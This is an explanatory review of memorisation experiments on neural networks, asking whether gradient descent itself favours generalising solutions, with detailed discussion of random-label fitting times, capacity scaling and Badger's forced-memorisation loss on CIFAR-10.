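# Is Gradient Descent Biased Towards Solutions That Generalise? The Evidence from Memorisation Experiments

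## The question and what would count as evidence

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs match a set of known examples. Nearly everyone who trains a large network uses some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error on those examples. The trained networks usually work well on new examples too, but the same networks, trained the same way, can also fit examples that contain no pattern. Researchers therefore want to know why training on natural data so rarely ends in rote memorisation, and whether gradient descent is the reason.

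### Training a classifier

Much of the experimental work uses image classifiers, and much of that uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships, frogs and aeroplanes. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network takes a photograph as a list of pixel values and outputs ten scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

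The weights start at random values, so the first answers are no better than guesses. The training loss measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. Calculus gives the direction in weight space (the set of all possible settings of the weights) in which the loss falls fastest, and gradient descent takes a small step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small batch of examples, often 128 of them. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a typical run lasts tens or hundreds of epochs.

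Training accuracy is the share of the training images that the network labels correctly. Test accuracy is the share it labels correctly among images held back from training. Random guessing among ten equally common classes scores about 10% on both measures.

### Many solutions to one training set

A model with two weights and one training example shows the difficulty. Suppose the model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the example has input (1, 1) and correct output 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly, and there are infinitely many such pairs. These pairs can give different outputs for other inputs. For the input (1, 0), the weights (1, 1) give 1 and (2.5, −0.5) give 2.5.

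A run of gradient descent ends at just one of these pairs. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so every step changes them by the same amount. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and one that starts at (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5), both with zero training loss. The solution depends on the method and the starting point.

Large networks have the same freedom on a much greater scale. They are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit the training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used a small version of Inception, an image network, with 1,649,402 weights for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They also proved that a simple two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, each a list of d numbers. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image,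 this is about 103,000 weights. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't establish whether training would find them.

Many of these solutions are the same classifier with different weights. Exchanging two units within a layer, along with their connections, does not change any of the network's answers. In some common networks, neither does doubling all the weights of one layer. The question here concerns solutions that agree on the training images but differ on new ones. Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others without an explicit term that favours them. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports a widespread belief that gradient-based training has an implicit bias towards solutions that generalise.

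A generalising solution is a setting of the weights that fits the training data and does well on unseen data from the same source. A memorising solution fits the training data but does no better than chance on unseen data. For example, suppose the training data are two well-separated clouds of points on a sheet of paper, 50 red and 50 blue. A line between the clouds is a generalising solution. A memorising solution could label the inside of a tiny circle around each red training point red, and the rest of the sheet blue. This gets all 100 training points right, but nearly every new red point will land outside the circles, so accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each colour will be about 50%, which is chance.

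In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained a small network on two such clouds. Starting from random weights, SGD found a boundary that left nearly the widest possible gap on both sides. Networks of this kind also have bad solutions. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) altered the loss so that a small network fitted 11 training points but got five chosen test points wrong.

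Papers in this literature use "memorisation" in different senses. Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, use "extreme memorization" only for perfect training accuracy with test accuracy at chance, which is the strict sense of a memorising solution. Badger (2022), in *Why Deep Learning Generalizes*, calls nearly the same condition severe overfitting. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, define memorisation as the behaviour of networks trained on noise. Many solutions fall between strict memorisation and good generalisation, with perfect training accuracy and test accuracy that is poor but well above chance.

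A network can also memorise some examples and still generalise. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of penguins, which are so unlike other birds that storing them as an exception may protect the rule for the rest. Statisticians call it benign overfitting when a model fits every training example, errors included, and still predicts well. Signs that a network has stored particular examples therefore do not prove that it has reached a memorising solution.

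### The puzzle and three claims about it

Zhang and colleagues trained a small Inception network on CIFAR-10 twice, without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (extra training images made by cropping or altering the originals). With the true labels, it reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. They then replaced every training label with a random one, kept the images and training settings the same, and trained it again. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy was 9.78%, which is about chance. The network can evidently memorise the whole training set, yet with the true labels it learns a solution that generalises far better.

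Some researchers think the mystery is overstated. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that much of this behaviour also occurs outside deep learning, and that decades-old frameworks can explain it formally. The two-weight model above shows that models other than neural networks can also fit the data perfectly in more than one way. This still leaves the question of what determines which perfect fit a particular network learns.

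Discussions of the puzzle often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that memorising solutions exist for natural data and that training can reach them. The random-label result comes close to proving this. A network that can fit 50,000 arbitrary labels can presumably fit 25,000 correct labels together with 25,000 random ones, so it would classify one half of CIFAR-10 correctly and the other half at chance. But this only shows that it can fail on the particular images that were given random labels. Zhang and colleagues found that networks pick up whatever signal remains in partly random labels, so this network would probably beat chance on new photographs. Establishing the claim requires weights that fit natural training data but fail on fresh data, and a training run that reaches them.

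A stronger claim is that memorising solutions are harder to reach than generalising ones. Testing this requires a measure of difficulty. Badger counts the epochs training takes to reach a given accuracy. Other possible measures are how often ordinary training ends at a memorising solution and what share of weight space such solutions occupy. These measures can disagree, because ordinary training might very rarely end at a solution that an experimenter could reach quickly by aiming for it.

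The most specific claim is that the optimiser, meaning gradient descent or one of its variants, causes the difference. This could be false even if the other two claims are true. If generalising solutions fill far more of weight space than memorising ones, as the volume hypothesis holds, then picking at random from the weights that fit the training data would also nearly always give a generalising solution. The difference would then not be due to gradient descent in particular. Testing this claim means changing the optimiser while holding everything else constant.

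It is difficult to compare SGD fairly with methods that use no gradients. Chiang and colleagues reported that such methods generalise about as well as SGD when there are few training examples. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that part of this similarity arose because the initial weights had put SGD at a disadvantage.

### What else could be responsible

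Four factors besides the optimiser could explain good test accuracy, and each can change test accuracy substantially while training accuracy stays at or very near 100%.

The architecture is the pattern of connections in the network. Inception is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters across the whole image. This suits photographs, because an object can appear anywhere in the frame. A fully connected network doesn't share filters in this way. Zhang and colleagues used SGD to train one with 1,735,178 weights, slightly more than their Inception had. It also fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly, but did much worse on the test set.

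The initial weights already mattered in the two-weight model. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied only the overall scale of the initial weights in a nine-layer convolutional network, which they trained with SGD at a low learning rate. Larger initial weights gave lower test accuracy, although every run fitted the training set almost completely. With Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each weight separately, test accuracy varied by 4.3 percentage points across the scales, compared with 26.5 for plain SGD. A well-tuned SGD recipe with a higher learning rate, weight decay and data augmentation removed the spread.

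Explicit regularisation means measures the experimenter adds to limit overfitting, such as weight decay, data augmentation and dropout, which switches off random parts of a layer during training. In the two-weight model, a slight weight decay would bring the run that started at (3, 0) nearly all the way to (1, 1). Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation, because their networks generalised well without it and could still fit random labels with most forms of it. Liu and colleagues found that it matters much more when a network is trained on random labels first and then, from those weights, on the true labels. Plain SGD then ended at a poor solution, but adding weight decay and data augmentation almost eliminated the damage.

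The data are the last candidate, and Zhang and colleagues' pair of runs isolates their effect because only the labels changed. Arpit and colleagues concluded more generally that no measure of capacity that ignores the training data is likely to explain how well a network generalises.

| What changed | Experiment | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture: convolutional to fully connected | Zhang and colleagues | 85.75% to 52.39% |
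| Initial weights: smallest to largest scale, plain SGD | Das and colleagues | 85.0% to 58.6% |
| Regularisation: none to weight decay and augmentation, after a start from random labels | Liu and colleagues | 56.0% to 94.2% |
| Data: true labels to random labels | Zhang and colleagues | 85.75% to 9.78% |

The networks and training settings differ between experiments, so the rows cannot be used to rank the causes. They do rule out any explanation based on the optimiser alone. The causes also interact, as the contrast between SGD and Adam shows, so it may make little sense to ask how much the optimiser contributes without specifying the rest of the setup.

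### Three tasks that go by the name of memorising

"Memorising is harder" is ambiguous even after one has settled on a measure of difficulty, because experimenters compare three different tasks.

Ordinary fitting means training on natural data with the correct labels and the usual loss. In noise fitting, the experimenter destroys the pattern in the training set, either by giving the images random labels that stay the same throughout training (random-label data) or by replacing the images with noise or scrambled pixels (random-input data). Nothing in these sets carries over to new examples, so every perfect fit is a memorising solution. Forced memorisation keeps the natural images and correct labels but changes the training so that test accuracy falls to chance. Badger did this with a loss that falls when the network makes mistakes on a second set of images.

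The claim that noise is harder to fit than ordinary data is about the data, namely that a dataset without patterns takes longer to fit than one with them. Zhang and colleagues found that random labels slow fitting by a small constant factor, and Arpit and colleagues found that the slowdown grows with the size of the training set. As Badger points out, changing the data changes which solutions count as fits. We therefore cannot infer how hard it would be to memorise natural images from the time a network needs to fit noise.

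Comparing forced memorisation with ordinary fitting comes closer to the original question, since the network and the training images are the same. Every solution to the forced task also solves the ordinary one, but only some ordinary solutions meet the extra condition. This is a strength of the design but also a weakness, because almost any added condition makes the target smaller. The loss also pulls the network in conflicting directions, towards right answers on one set of frogs and wrong answers on another. Some of the extra epochs may be due to this conflict, and those would be little evidence of how ordinary training avoids memorising solutions.

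Forced memorisation and noise fitting both end at chance on the test set, but they differ in whether the images contain patterns. Badger found that natural images were harder to memorise than noise, and that mixing noise into them reduced the number of epochs required. This is compatible with noise taking longer than ordinary fitting, because whether memorisation is relatively slow depends on the task it is compared with.

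### Kinds of evidence

Timing experiments on natural and random data measure how much patterns help a network to fit its training set, but they cannot show which of several solutions to the same data is easier to reach. Experiments that force a network to memorise natural images can show this, subject to the worry about conflicting losses, and a single success is enough to prove that training can reach a memorising solution. Researchers also track which examples a network gets right early in training and which wrong labels it keeps, to learn how it reaches a solution as well as which one it reaches. On small arithmetic problems, networks often fit the training set long before test accuracy rises, a late jump known as grokking. Any claim of a general preference for generalising solutions has to allow for these cases, in which memorising comes first. Mathematical analysis of the gradient can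 supply a mechanism, but usually for networks much simpler than the ones in use.

The best way to see what the optimiser contributes is to remove it. In guess and check, experimenters draw weights at random until a setting fits the training data, then measure its test accuracy. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of examples, so Peleg and Hein used only two-class problems with very few training images. Theory can address larger problems. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove that weights drawn at random from all those that fit will generalise, given enough data, if a much smaller network could explain the same data. Nobody can carry out such a draw for a large network, so the theorem shows what an unbiased optimiser could achieve but not what SGD does. The question also applies to language models and image generators, which are much larger. In these systems,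 memorising usually means reproducing particular training examples, and it can occur alongside good performance on new ones.

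## How long networks take to fit natural and random data

The most direct way to compare learning with memorising is to train the same network separately on natural data and on a scrambled copy, and count the epochs each takes. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2016 experiments became the model for later ones, adapted the idea from randomisation tests in statistics, which repeat an analysis on deliberately shuffled data. Most of their networks had little difficulty with the scrambled copies, although Zhang and colleagues had expected training to fail to converge or to slow down substantially.

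### Six versions of CIFAR-10

The experiment used the original data set and five altered versions of it.

| Version | Images | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True labels | Original | Original |
| Partially corrupted labels | Original | Each label has probability p of changing to a random class |
| Random labels | Original | All random |
| Shuffled pixels | One rearrangement of the pixels, the same for every training and test image | Original |
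| Random pixels | A different rearrangement for each image | Original |
| Gaussian | Random noise with the same mean and variance as the photographs | Original |

These alterations destroy different amounts of pattern. A network can still learn from shuffled pixels because every image is scrambled in the same way. The random-pixel version destroys an image's shapes but keeps its pixel values. This may preserve a faint link between image and label (pictures of ships tend to contain a lot of blue, for example), but the Gaussian version removes that link too.

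Zhang and colleagues trained with SGD and momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. The learning rate began at 0.1 for the small Inception network and at 0.01 for the others, and it fell by 5% after every epoch. They switched off explicit regularisation and left all other settings as they were for the true labels. Five networks, with between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, fitted the random labels completely or almost completely:

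| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 100% | 10.12% | 82.00% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

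Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network using the averages of each batch. Removing it lowered test accuracy by a few points but did not stop the network from fitting random labels. The fully connected networks generalise much worse than the convolutional ones but fitted random labels about as well, so a network's ability to fit noise is evidently separate from its ability to generalise.

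The result also held, less perfectly, on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, compared with 99.53% on the true ones. After training on random labels, its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned any settings for the random labels and thought some tuning would probably have produced a perfect fit. With dropout and weight decay, the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. The one clear failure was on CIFAR-10, where AlexNet with weight decay did not converge on random labels.

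Zhang and colleagues report that random labels lengthened training only by "a small constant factor". The loss took longer to start falling than with true labels, but then fell quickly. When only some of the labels were corrupted, networks took longer to converge as the share of corrupted labels increased.

The networks began to fit random pixels and Gaussian noise sooner than photographs with random labels, even though the noise images contain no pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs of the same class resemble each other. If one picture of a frog on grass is labelled "ship" and another "truck", the network has to learn to separate two similar inputs. Noise images all differ from each other, so the network can give each one an arbitrary label without disturbing its answers for the rest. Zhang and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation and did not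 test it. It would also explain why correctly labelled photographs are easier to fit, since similar images then share a label.

The falling learning rate makes these comparisons harder to interpret. The rate drops by 5% per epoch, so after 50 epochs it is about 8% of its initial value. Even over an endless run, the learning rates would add up to only 20 epochs at the initial rate. Late epochs therefore do much less than early ones, and a network that is slow to start fitting its data has to do most of the fitting with small steps. For this reason, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the comparison at a constant learning rate, noting that the original schedule "might conflate the results". One network in that paper, an LSTM (a type that processes sequences), was too small to memorise its random labels completely, even in 200 epochs.

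There is little doubt that networks take longer to fit random data than natural data. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021), for example, reports that a network takes longer to reach zero training error on random labels than on true ones. The size of the gap is less certain, and later experiments give reasons to doubt that it is a constant factor.

### Larger data sets and smaller networks

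Arpit and colleagues measured how the gap depends on the size of the data set and of the network. They trained two-layer fully connected networks, the type they used for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and counted the epochs each network took to reach 100% training accuracy. They controlled the amount of noise by replacing the images in a chosen share of the training examples with Gaussian noise.

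One series of experiments varied the number of units per layer while keeping the data set at 50,000 examples, and the other varied the number of examples while keeping 4,096 units in each layer. Shrinking the network or enlarging the data set slowed training on both natural data and noise, but much more on noise. Extra units also stopped helping sooner on natural data, which suggests that natural data need less capacity.

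Arpit and colleagues explain this by redundancy in natural data. If images have a real relationship to their labels, the ten-thousandth example mostly repeats information in the others, and a network that has learned the relationship may classify it correctly before seeing it. A new noise example repeats nothing, so the network has to store it separately. Eventually there are more noise examples than the network can memorise. The researchers concluded that their networks were extracting patterns from natural data, because pure memorisation would have slowed down just as much on natural data as on noise.

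### Measurements from 2026

Attri and Guth (2026) quantified these effects in *Memorization in image classification*, and one of their results was in the opposite direction. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, random labels or random pixels. Their random-pixel images were freshly sampled noise with the original labels, which is closer to the Gaussian images used in 2016 than to the rearranged photographs then called random pixels.

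Each network had three convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer. The networks had eight different widths, ranging from one-sixteenth of the standard width to eight times the standard. The five training sets had 3,125, 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 images, and each larger set contained all the smaller ones. A run ended when the network reached 100% training accuracy or after 100 epochs.

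Attri and Guth studied the speed of fitting most closely in networks of four times the standard width. They recorded t95, the first epoch at which training accuracy reached 95%. An epoch shows every image once, so t95 is also the number of showings that each image receives. With a batch size of 108 and a learning rate of 0.01, they found that a simple formula described the results:

t95(n) = a + b/n

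The variable n is the number of training images. (If it were the fraction of CIFAR-10 instead, the formula would give more than 70,000 epochs for the full data set, but the runs lasted at most 100.) The constant a is the number of showings per image that the formula predicts for an unlimited data set, and b/n is the number of additional showings, which shrinks as the data set grows. The constant a was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while b was nearly the same for all three, between 72,000 and 78,000.

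If b is 75,000, then b/n is 1.5 for 50,000 images, and the formula gives 11.8 epochs for true labels and 36.2 for random ones, which is about 3 times as long. For 3,125 images, b/n is 24, and the formula gives 34.3 and 58.7 epochs, a ratio of only about 1.7. At least in these networks, the ratio therefore grows with the amount of data, as Arpit and colleagues had found.

In these networks, a larger set of images with random labels takes fewer epochs to fit than a smaller one, 36 instead of 59, whereas Arpit and colleagues found that a larger set of noise examples took more. A drop is expected with true labels, because learning one photograph helps with the others. It is surprising with random labels, because one image's label gives no information about another's. If the network stored each image and its label independently, the number of epochs would not depend on how many images there were.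 Random pixels gave the same result, so the effect does not require the images to share edges, textures or objects.

These numbers are tentative because each combination of settings was run only once. Attri and Guth present the formula as a summary of their measurements, not as a general law. The random-pixel runs were irregular, and several never reached 95%. The difference between 34.7 and 29.4 is weak support for the 2016 observation that networks begin to fit noise images sooner than relabelled photographs.

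The runs at other widths show how much capacity each task requires. Networks of many widths could fit the true labels at every data set size, but random labels required wider networks as the number of images increased. Attri and Guth plotted the boundary between success and failure on logarithmic scales and found roughly straight lines, so the necessary width grows as a power of the number of images. At the fixed batch size, the exponent was about 0.2 to 0.4 for true labels, 0.4 for random labels and 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels. A data set 16 times as large needs a network about 3 times as wide if the exponent is 0.4, and about 7 times as wide if it is 0.7. Since the number of weights in such a network grows roughly with the square of its width, an exponent of 0.5 would mean that the number of weights must grow in proportion to the number of images.

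Random pixels thus require the widest networks, although a wide enough network seems to fit them slightly faster than random labels. One kind of data can therefore be "harder" than another in the sense of requiring more capacity, without taking longer to fit.

### Is more random data harder or easier to fit?

Spare capacity is the obvious possible explanation for the conflict. More noise might slow down a network that is nearly full but not one that is nearly empty. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured this relationship in small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each training example was a sequence of four random symbols, with another random symbol as the correct answer.

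They began by estimating how much random information a network can store. A random label with V equally likely values holds log₂V bits, and their networks could hold about 0.785 bits per weight. They then defined the capacity fraction f as the information in the training labels divided by the capacity of the network. The number of epochs to 99% training accuracy depended mainly on f, whatever the size of the network or data set, and was approximately

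T = 12.07 × e^(11.1f)

The formula gives 21 epochs at f = 0.05, and doubling the data to f = 0.1 raises this only to 37. Doubling the data from f = 0.25 to f = 0.5 raises it from about 190 to about 3,100. How much extra noise slows training therefore depends on the starting value of f.

The true curve is probably even steeper at the top, because Song and Ye left out the slowest runs, the 1,076 out of 4,400 that did not reach 99% within 5,000 epochs. When they allowed more time, two runs with f at about 0.49 took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs, roughly four times what the formula gives. With f at 0.56 and 0.60, none of their runs succeeded within 30,000 epochs.

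*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) provides a simpler demonstration, using an extra output module that has to predict random labels for the images of CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes. A large module reached 100% accuracy on the whole set, but a small one could fit only small subsets.

Capacity explains much of what Attri and Guth found. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. The networks in the timing experiment had millions of weights. By the transformer estimate, which may not apply exactly here, the labels would take up a small percentage of their capacity, where the curve rises slowly. In the narrow networks, by contrast, more random data made fitting harder, and often impossible within 100 epochs.

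It is less clear that capacity explains why Arpit and colleagues' network needed more epochs to fit noise as the data set grew. The network had two layers of 4,096 units, which gives it about 20 million weights if its inputs were MNIST digits. By the same rough estimate, 50,000 labels would fill only about 1% of its capacity.

The accuracy threshold could account for some of the difference. If a network learns a tenth of the remaining examples in each epoch, it will reach 95% accuracy after about 28 epochs, however large the data set is. To learn the last example, it will need about 76 epochs for 3,125 examples and about 103 for 50,000. A threshold of 100%, which Arpit and colleagues used, can therefore make larger data sets seem to take longer to fit when a threshold of 95% would not. But Attri and Guth found that their wide networks also took fewer epochs to reach 100% on larger sets of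 random labels, so the threshold alone cannot explain the reversed trend.

The measured fitting time also depends on how researchers score accuracy. Song and Ye scored each batch during the epoch, with dropout on. When they instead scored the network at the end of each epoch with dropout off, it reached the same threshold 2 to 14 times sooner, and the difference was greatest for the narrowest networks. The scoring method therefore changes the apparent effect of network size as well as the overall speed. Epoch counts from different papers are comparable only if accuracy was scored the same way.

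Another explanation concerns what happens within an epoch. The weights change once per batch, so with a batch size of 108 a network makes about 29 updates per epoch on 3,125 images and about 463 on 50,000. An epoch on the larger set is 16 times as much training. Counting updates instead of epochs turns the surprising result around:

| Data | Epochs to 95%: 3,125 images | Epochs to 95%: 50,000 images | Updates to 95%: 3,125 images | Updates to 95%: 50,000 images |
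| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True labels | 34 | 12 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Random labels | 59 | 36 | 1,700 | 16,800 |
| Random pixels | 53 | 31 | 1,500 | 14,300 |

The numbers in the table come from the fitted formula with b = 75,000, not from individual runs. With random labels, the larger data set takes about 10 times as many updates in total, although each image needs to be shown fewer times.

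A possible explanation comes from multiplying both sides of the formula by n, which gives the total number of image showings, a × n + b. The term b is about 75,000 showings, or roughly 700 updates, which a run needs regardless of how many images there are. Every run may begin with a start-up phase of about that length, during which the network's weights reach a usable state. Those 700 updates take 24 epochs on 3,125 images but only one and a half on 50,000. The similar values of b for all three kinds of data fit this explanation, but Attri and Guth did not identify the mechanism, and fitting a formula with two constants to five dataset sizes cannot establish one.

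They ran a second series to separate the effects of batch size and number of updates. The batch size grew with the data set, from 108 to 1,728, which kept the number of updates per epoch at about 29. The learning rate grew in proportion, from 0.01 to 0.16. Networks still memorised larger sets of random labels in fewer epochs, so the extra updates are not strictly necessary for this advantage. With random pixels, however, the advantage disappeared for the larger sets, and with 12,500 images or more the networks failed to memorise everything within 100 epochs.

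This control does not equalise the total learning rate per epoch across data set sizes. On the full data set, 463 updates at a rate of 0.01 and 29 updates at a rate of 0.16 both total about 4.6. On the smallest set, the total is 0.29. Under both policies, the weights can therefore move much further in one epoch on a large data set than on a small one. The results are compatible with random labels taking fewer epochs in larger sets simply because each epoch contains more training. Testing this would require runs in which the batch size grows with the data set while the learning rate stays the same.

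The effect of batch size also varies between setups. In Song and Ye's experiments, larger batches made random data easier to memorise when capacity was tight. Of 45 comparable runs at each batch size, 5 reached the threshold with batches of 128, 18 with 512, 23 with 2,048, and 31 when each update used the whole data set. Their strong weight decay may be part of the reason, because it shrinks the weights at every update, and smaller batches mean more updates before an example is repeated.

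Some of the conflict therefore remains. Arpit and colleagues do not give a batch size in their description of the training setup. If it was fixed, their networks also made more updates per epoch on larger data sets, yet still needed more epochs. Their experiment differed from the later one in architecture, images, use of momentum and accuracy threshold, and nobody in these studies changed those factors one at a time. Fitting more random data requires more capacity and, in the cases measured, more updates, but whether it also requires more epochs depends on the setup.

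### What a difference in fitting time can show

The gap between how long networks take to fit natural data and random data is evidence that training uses patterns shared between examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all the training examples and gives a new image the label of the most similar stored one, fits random labels exactly as fast as true ones, because storing a wrong label takes no longer than storing a right one. A network that worked this way would show no gap. The mathematics of the gradient also gives a reason to expect training to use shared patterns.

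The gap between the times needed to fit natural and random data depends on both the data and the learner, including its training settings. With the same network and optimiser, the gap grew from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 3 when only the number of images changed. Arpit and colleagues found that explicit regularisation, especially dropout, could greatly slow the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on natural data.

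Using the same settings for natural and random data is the right way to show that the change of data caused the slowdown, but it can also affect the size of the slowdown. Researchers usually choose settings that work well on natural data, and these may suit noise badly. In one of the wide transformers that Song and Ye trained on random data, raising the learning rate tenfold cut the time to fit from about 120 epochs to 17. In a narrower one, the middle of three learning rates was the fastest. Tuning the learning rate separately for each kind of data might give quite a different ratio of fitting times.

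The comparisons of natural and random data vary the data but not the optimiser, so they cannot show what a different optimiser would have done. Even guess and check, which uses no gradients, could produce the same kind of gap. Suppose the training set has five almost identical frogs and five almost identical ships. Nearly any setting of the weights will give all the frogs one answer and all the ships one answer. If the four possible combinations are equally likely, about one draw in four will fit the true labels. Song and Ye point out that for random labels with V classes, the share of weight space that fits n examples is V^(−n) on average. For two classes and ten examples, this is 1 in 1,024. Guess and check would thus take hundreds of times longer on the random labels, and the difference would come entirely from the network and the images.

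Zhang and colleagues similarly concluded that whatever makes training easy cannot be what makes networks generalise, because training remained easy on random labels, where generalising is impossible. This is a little too strong if it means that ease of training and generalisation have nothing in common, because training was still faster on the data that allowed generalisation. But it is a good reason not to use training speed as a proxy for generalisation. To measure how much the optimiser contributes to the gap in fitting times, one would have to train the same network from the same initial weights on both kinds of data with several optimisers, each tuned separately for each kind. One could then see whether the ratio of fitting times changed between optimisers.

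## Making a network memorise natural data

The timing experiments compared how long networks took to fit different data. In a single-author technical report, Badger instead kept the data the same and changed the loss to force memorisation. Badger claims that a network that normally generalises on a dataset can also memorise it, but that gradient descent takes far longer to find weights that do this.

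### Subtracting the held-out loss

Badger's first version of the loss starts from the usual training loss and subtracts the loss on a second set of correctly labelled images:

J = L(training images) − L(held-out images)

J falls when the network gets training images right, and it also falls when the network gets held-out images wrong.

In this form the objective is unstable. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it has no upper limit. Once the held-out loss is larger than the training loss, the network can lower J indefinitely by making all its scores more extreme, without changing any of its answers. Badger prevented this by first passing the scores through a softmax, a function that turns ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software's cross-entropy function already contains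 a softmax, so the scores went through two. With ten classes, this confines the loss on any image to between about 1.46, when the network is certain and right, and 2.46, when it is certain and wrong.

Badger used Adam to train a five-layer network with 905,930 weights on 10,240 CIFAR-10 photographs. The held-out set was the first 10,000 test photographs. With the subtracted loss, training accuracy rose above 90% while held-out accuracy fell to 2.4%. With the ordinary loss, the same network reached about 60% test accuracy by the time its training accuracy was 90%. Training with the subtracted loss took many more epochs.

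An accuracy of 2.4% is well below chance, and Badger calls it "anti-learning". The held-out images were part of the loss, so the network had in effect been trained to get them wrong. To see whether the failure extended to other pictures, Badger divided a training set into two halves, subtracted the loss on one half from the loss on the other, and tested the network on images from neither. It overfitted here too, in the sense that its test accuracy was lower than its training accuracy. This shows that gradient descent can reach weights that fit correctly labelled photographs but do badly on new ones, which random-label experiments could not establish.

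A second version of the loss is designed to bring held-out accuracy down to chance instead of zero. It subtracts the held-out loss only while held-out accuracy is above a threshold k, and is otherwise the ordinary loss. Badger compared accuracy with the threshold at the start of each epoch, and set k to 11% in a comparison of 5,120 photographs with 5,120 images of fixed Gaussian noise. The network needed more epochs to memorise the photographs than the noise, and mixing noise into photographs made memorising quicker. Increasing the dataset from 2,560 to about 10,000 images made photographs harder to memorise and noise easier. ResNet18, a larger and more modern image network, showed the same two trends.

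In a third version, Badger set a target for held-out accuracy. The loss added the held-out term when accuracy was below the target and subtracted it when accuracy was above. Training was easier with higher targets.

### Reluctance to memorise, or contradictory demands?

Badger concludes that gradient descent has great difficulty finding memorising weights for natural images. The epoch counts are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the second loss almost always differs between photographs and noise.

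Nothing a network learns from one set of noise images helps it with another, so held-out accuracy on noise stays near 10%. The penalty applies only above 11%, and a network guessing at random on 5,120 images will score above that less than 1% of the time. Memorising noise under this loss is therefore almost the same task as ordinary training on noise.

A network trained on photographs soon exceeds the threshold, since without the penalty it would reach about 60% held-out accuracy. Throughout the next epoch, the loss rewards the answer "frog" on the training frogs and any other answer on the held-out ones, although the two groups of pictures look alike. If this drives held-out accuracy below 11%, ordinary training resumes and accuracy can climb again. A run may therefore spend many epochs alternately learning and unlearning what frogs look like. In both of Badger's comparisons, photographs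 against noise and memorising against ordinary training, the penalty is active in the slower run.

The effect of dataset size has a similar explanation. The held-out set grew along with the training set, so each training photograph resembled more of the pictures that the network had to get wrong. A larger training set also teaches the network more about frogs in general, which the penalty then has to undo. Larger sets of noise took fewer epochs in Attri and Guth's ordinary training too, possibly because an epoch on a larger set contains more updates. The results for different target accuracies don't settle the matter either, because a target close to 60% requires less memorising but also creates less conflict.

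The doubled softmax may add to the delay. A confident mistake produces a large gradient under the usual cross-entropy, but the extra softmax makes the gradient very small whenever the network is confident, even when it is wrong. If the penalty has pushed the network towards confident wrong answers on some training frogs as well as the held-out ones, the network will be slow to correct them. Badger also used the extra softmax in ordinary training, which keeps the comparison consistent, but ordinary training seldom has to reverse confident answers. Badger made one exception. ResNet18 memorised noise slowly at every dataset size with the extra softmax, for reasons Badger could not explain, so Badger removed it for the noise runs and kept it for the photographs.

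A fairer test would apply the same loss to both kinds of data. One could give the held-out images fixed random labels and train on them together with the correctly labelled images. A network that fitted everything would then score about 10% against the held-out images' true labels, and the number of images to fit would be the same for photographs and noise.

Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, had already used a similar method. They trained ResNet-32 on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs plus an "attack set" of wrongly labelled ones from the remaining 40,000. By changing the size and weight of the attack set, they obtained solutions with a wide range of test accuracies, all of which fitted the 10,000 photographs almost perfectly. They did this to study the solutions rather than to time the training.

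Even if the losses were equal, similar photographs would carry different labels, a conflict that does not arise with noise. One could measure the effect of this conflict by replacing the held-out photographs with pictures that look nothing like the training images, such as house numbers, and keeping everything else the same. Any extra epochs needed with the photographs would then be due to their resemblance to the training images.

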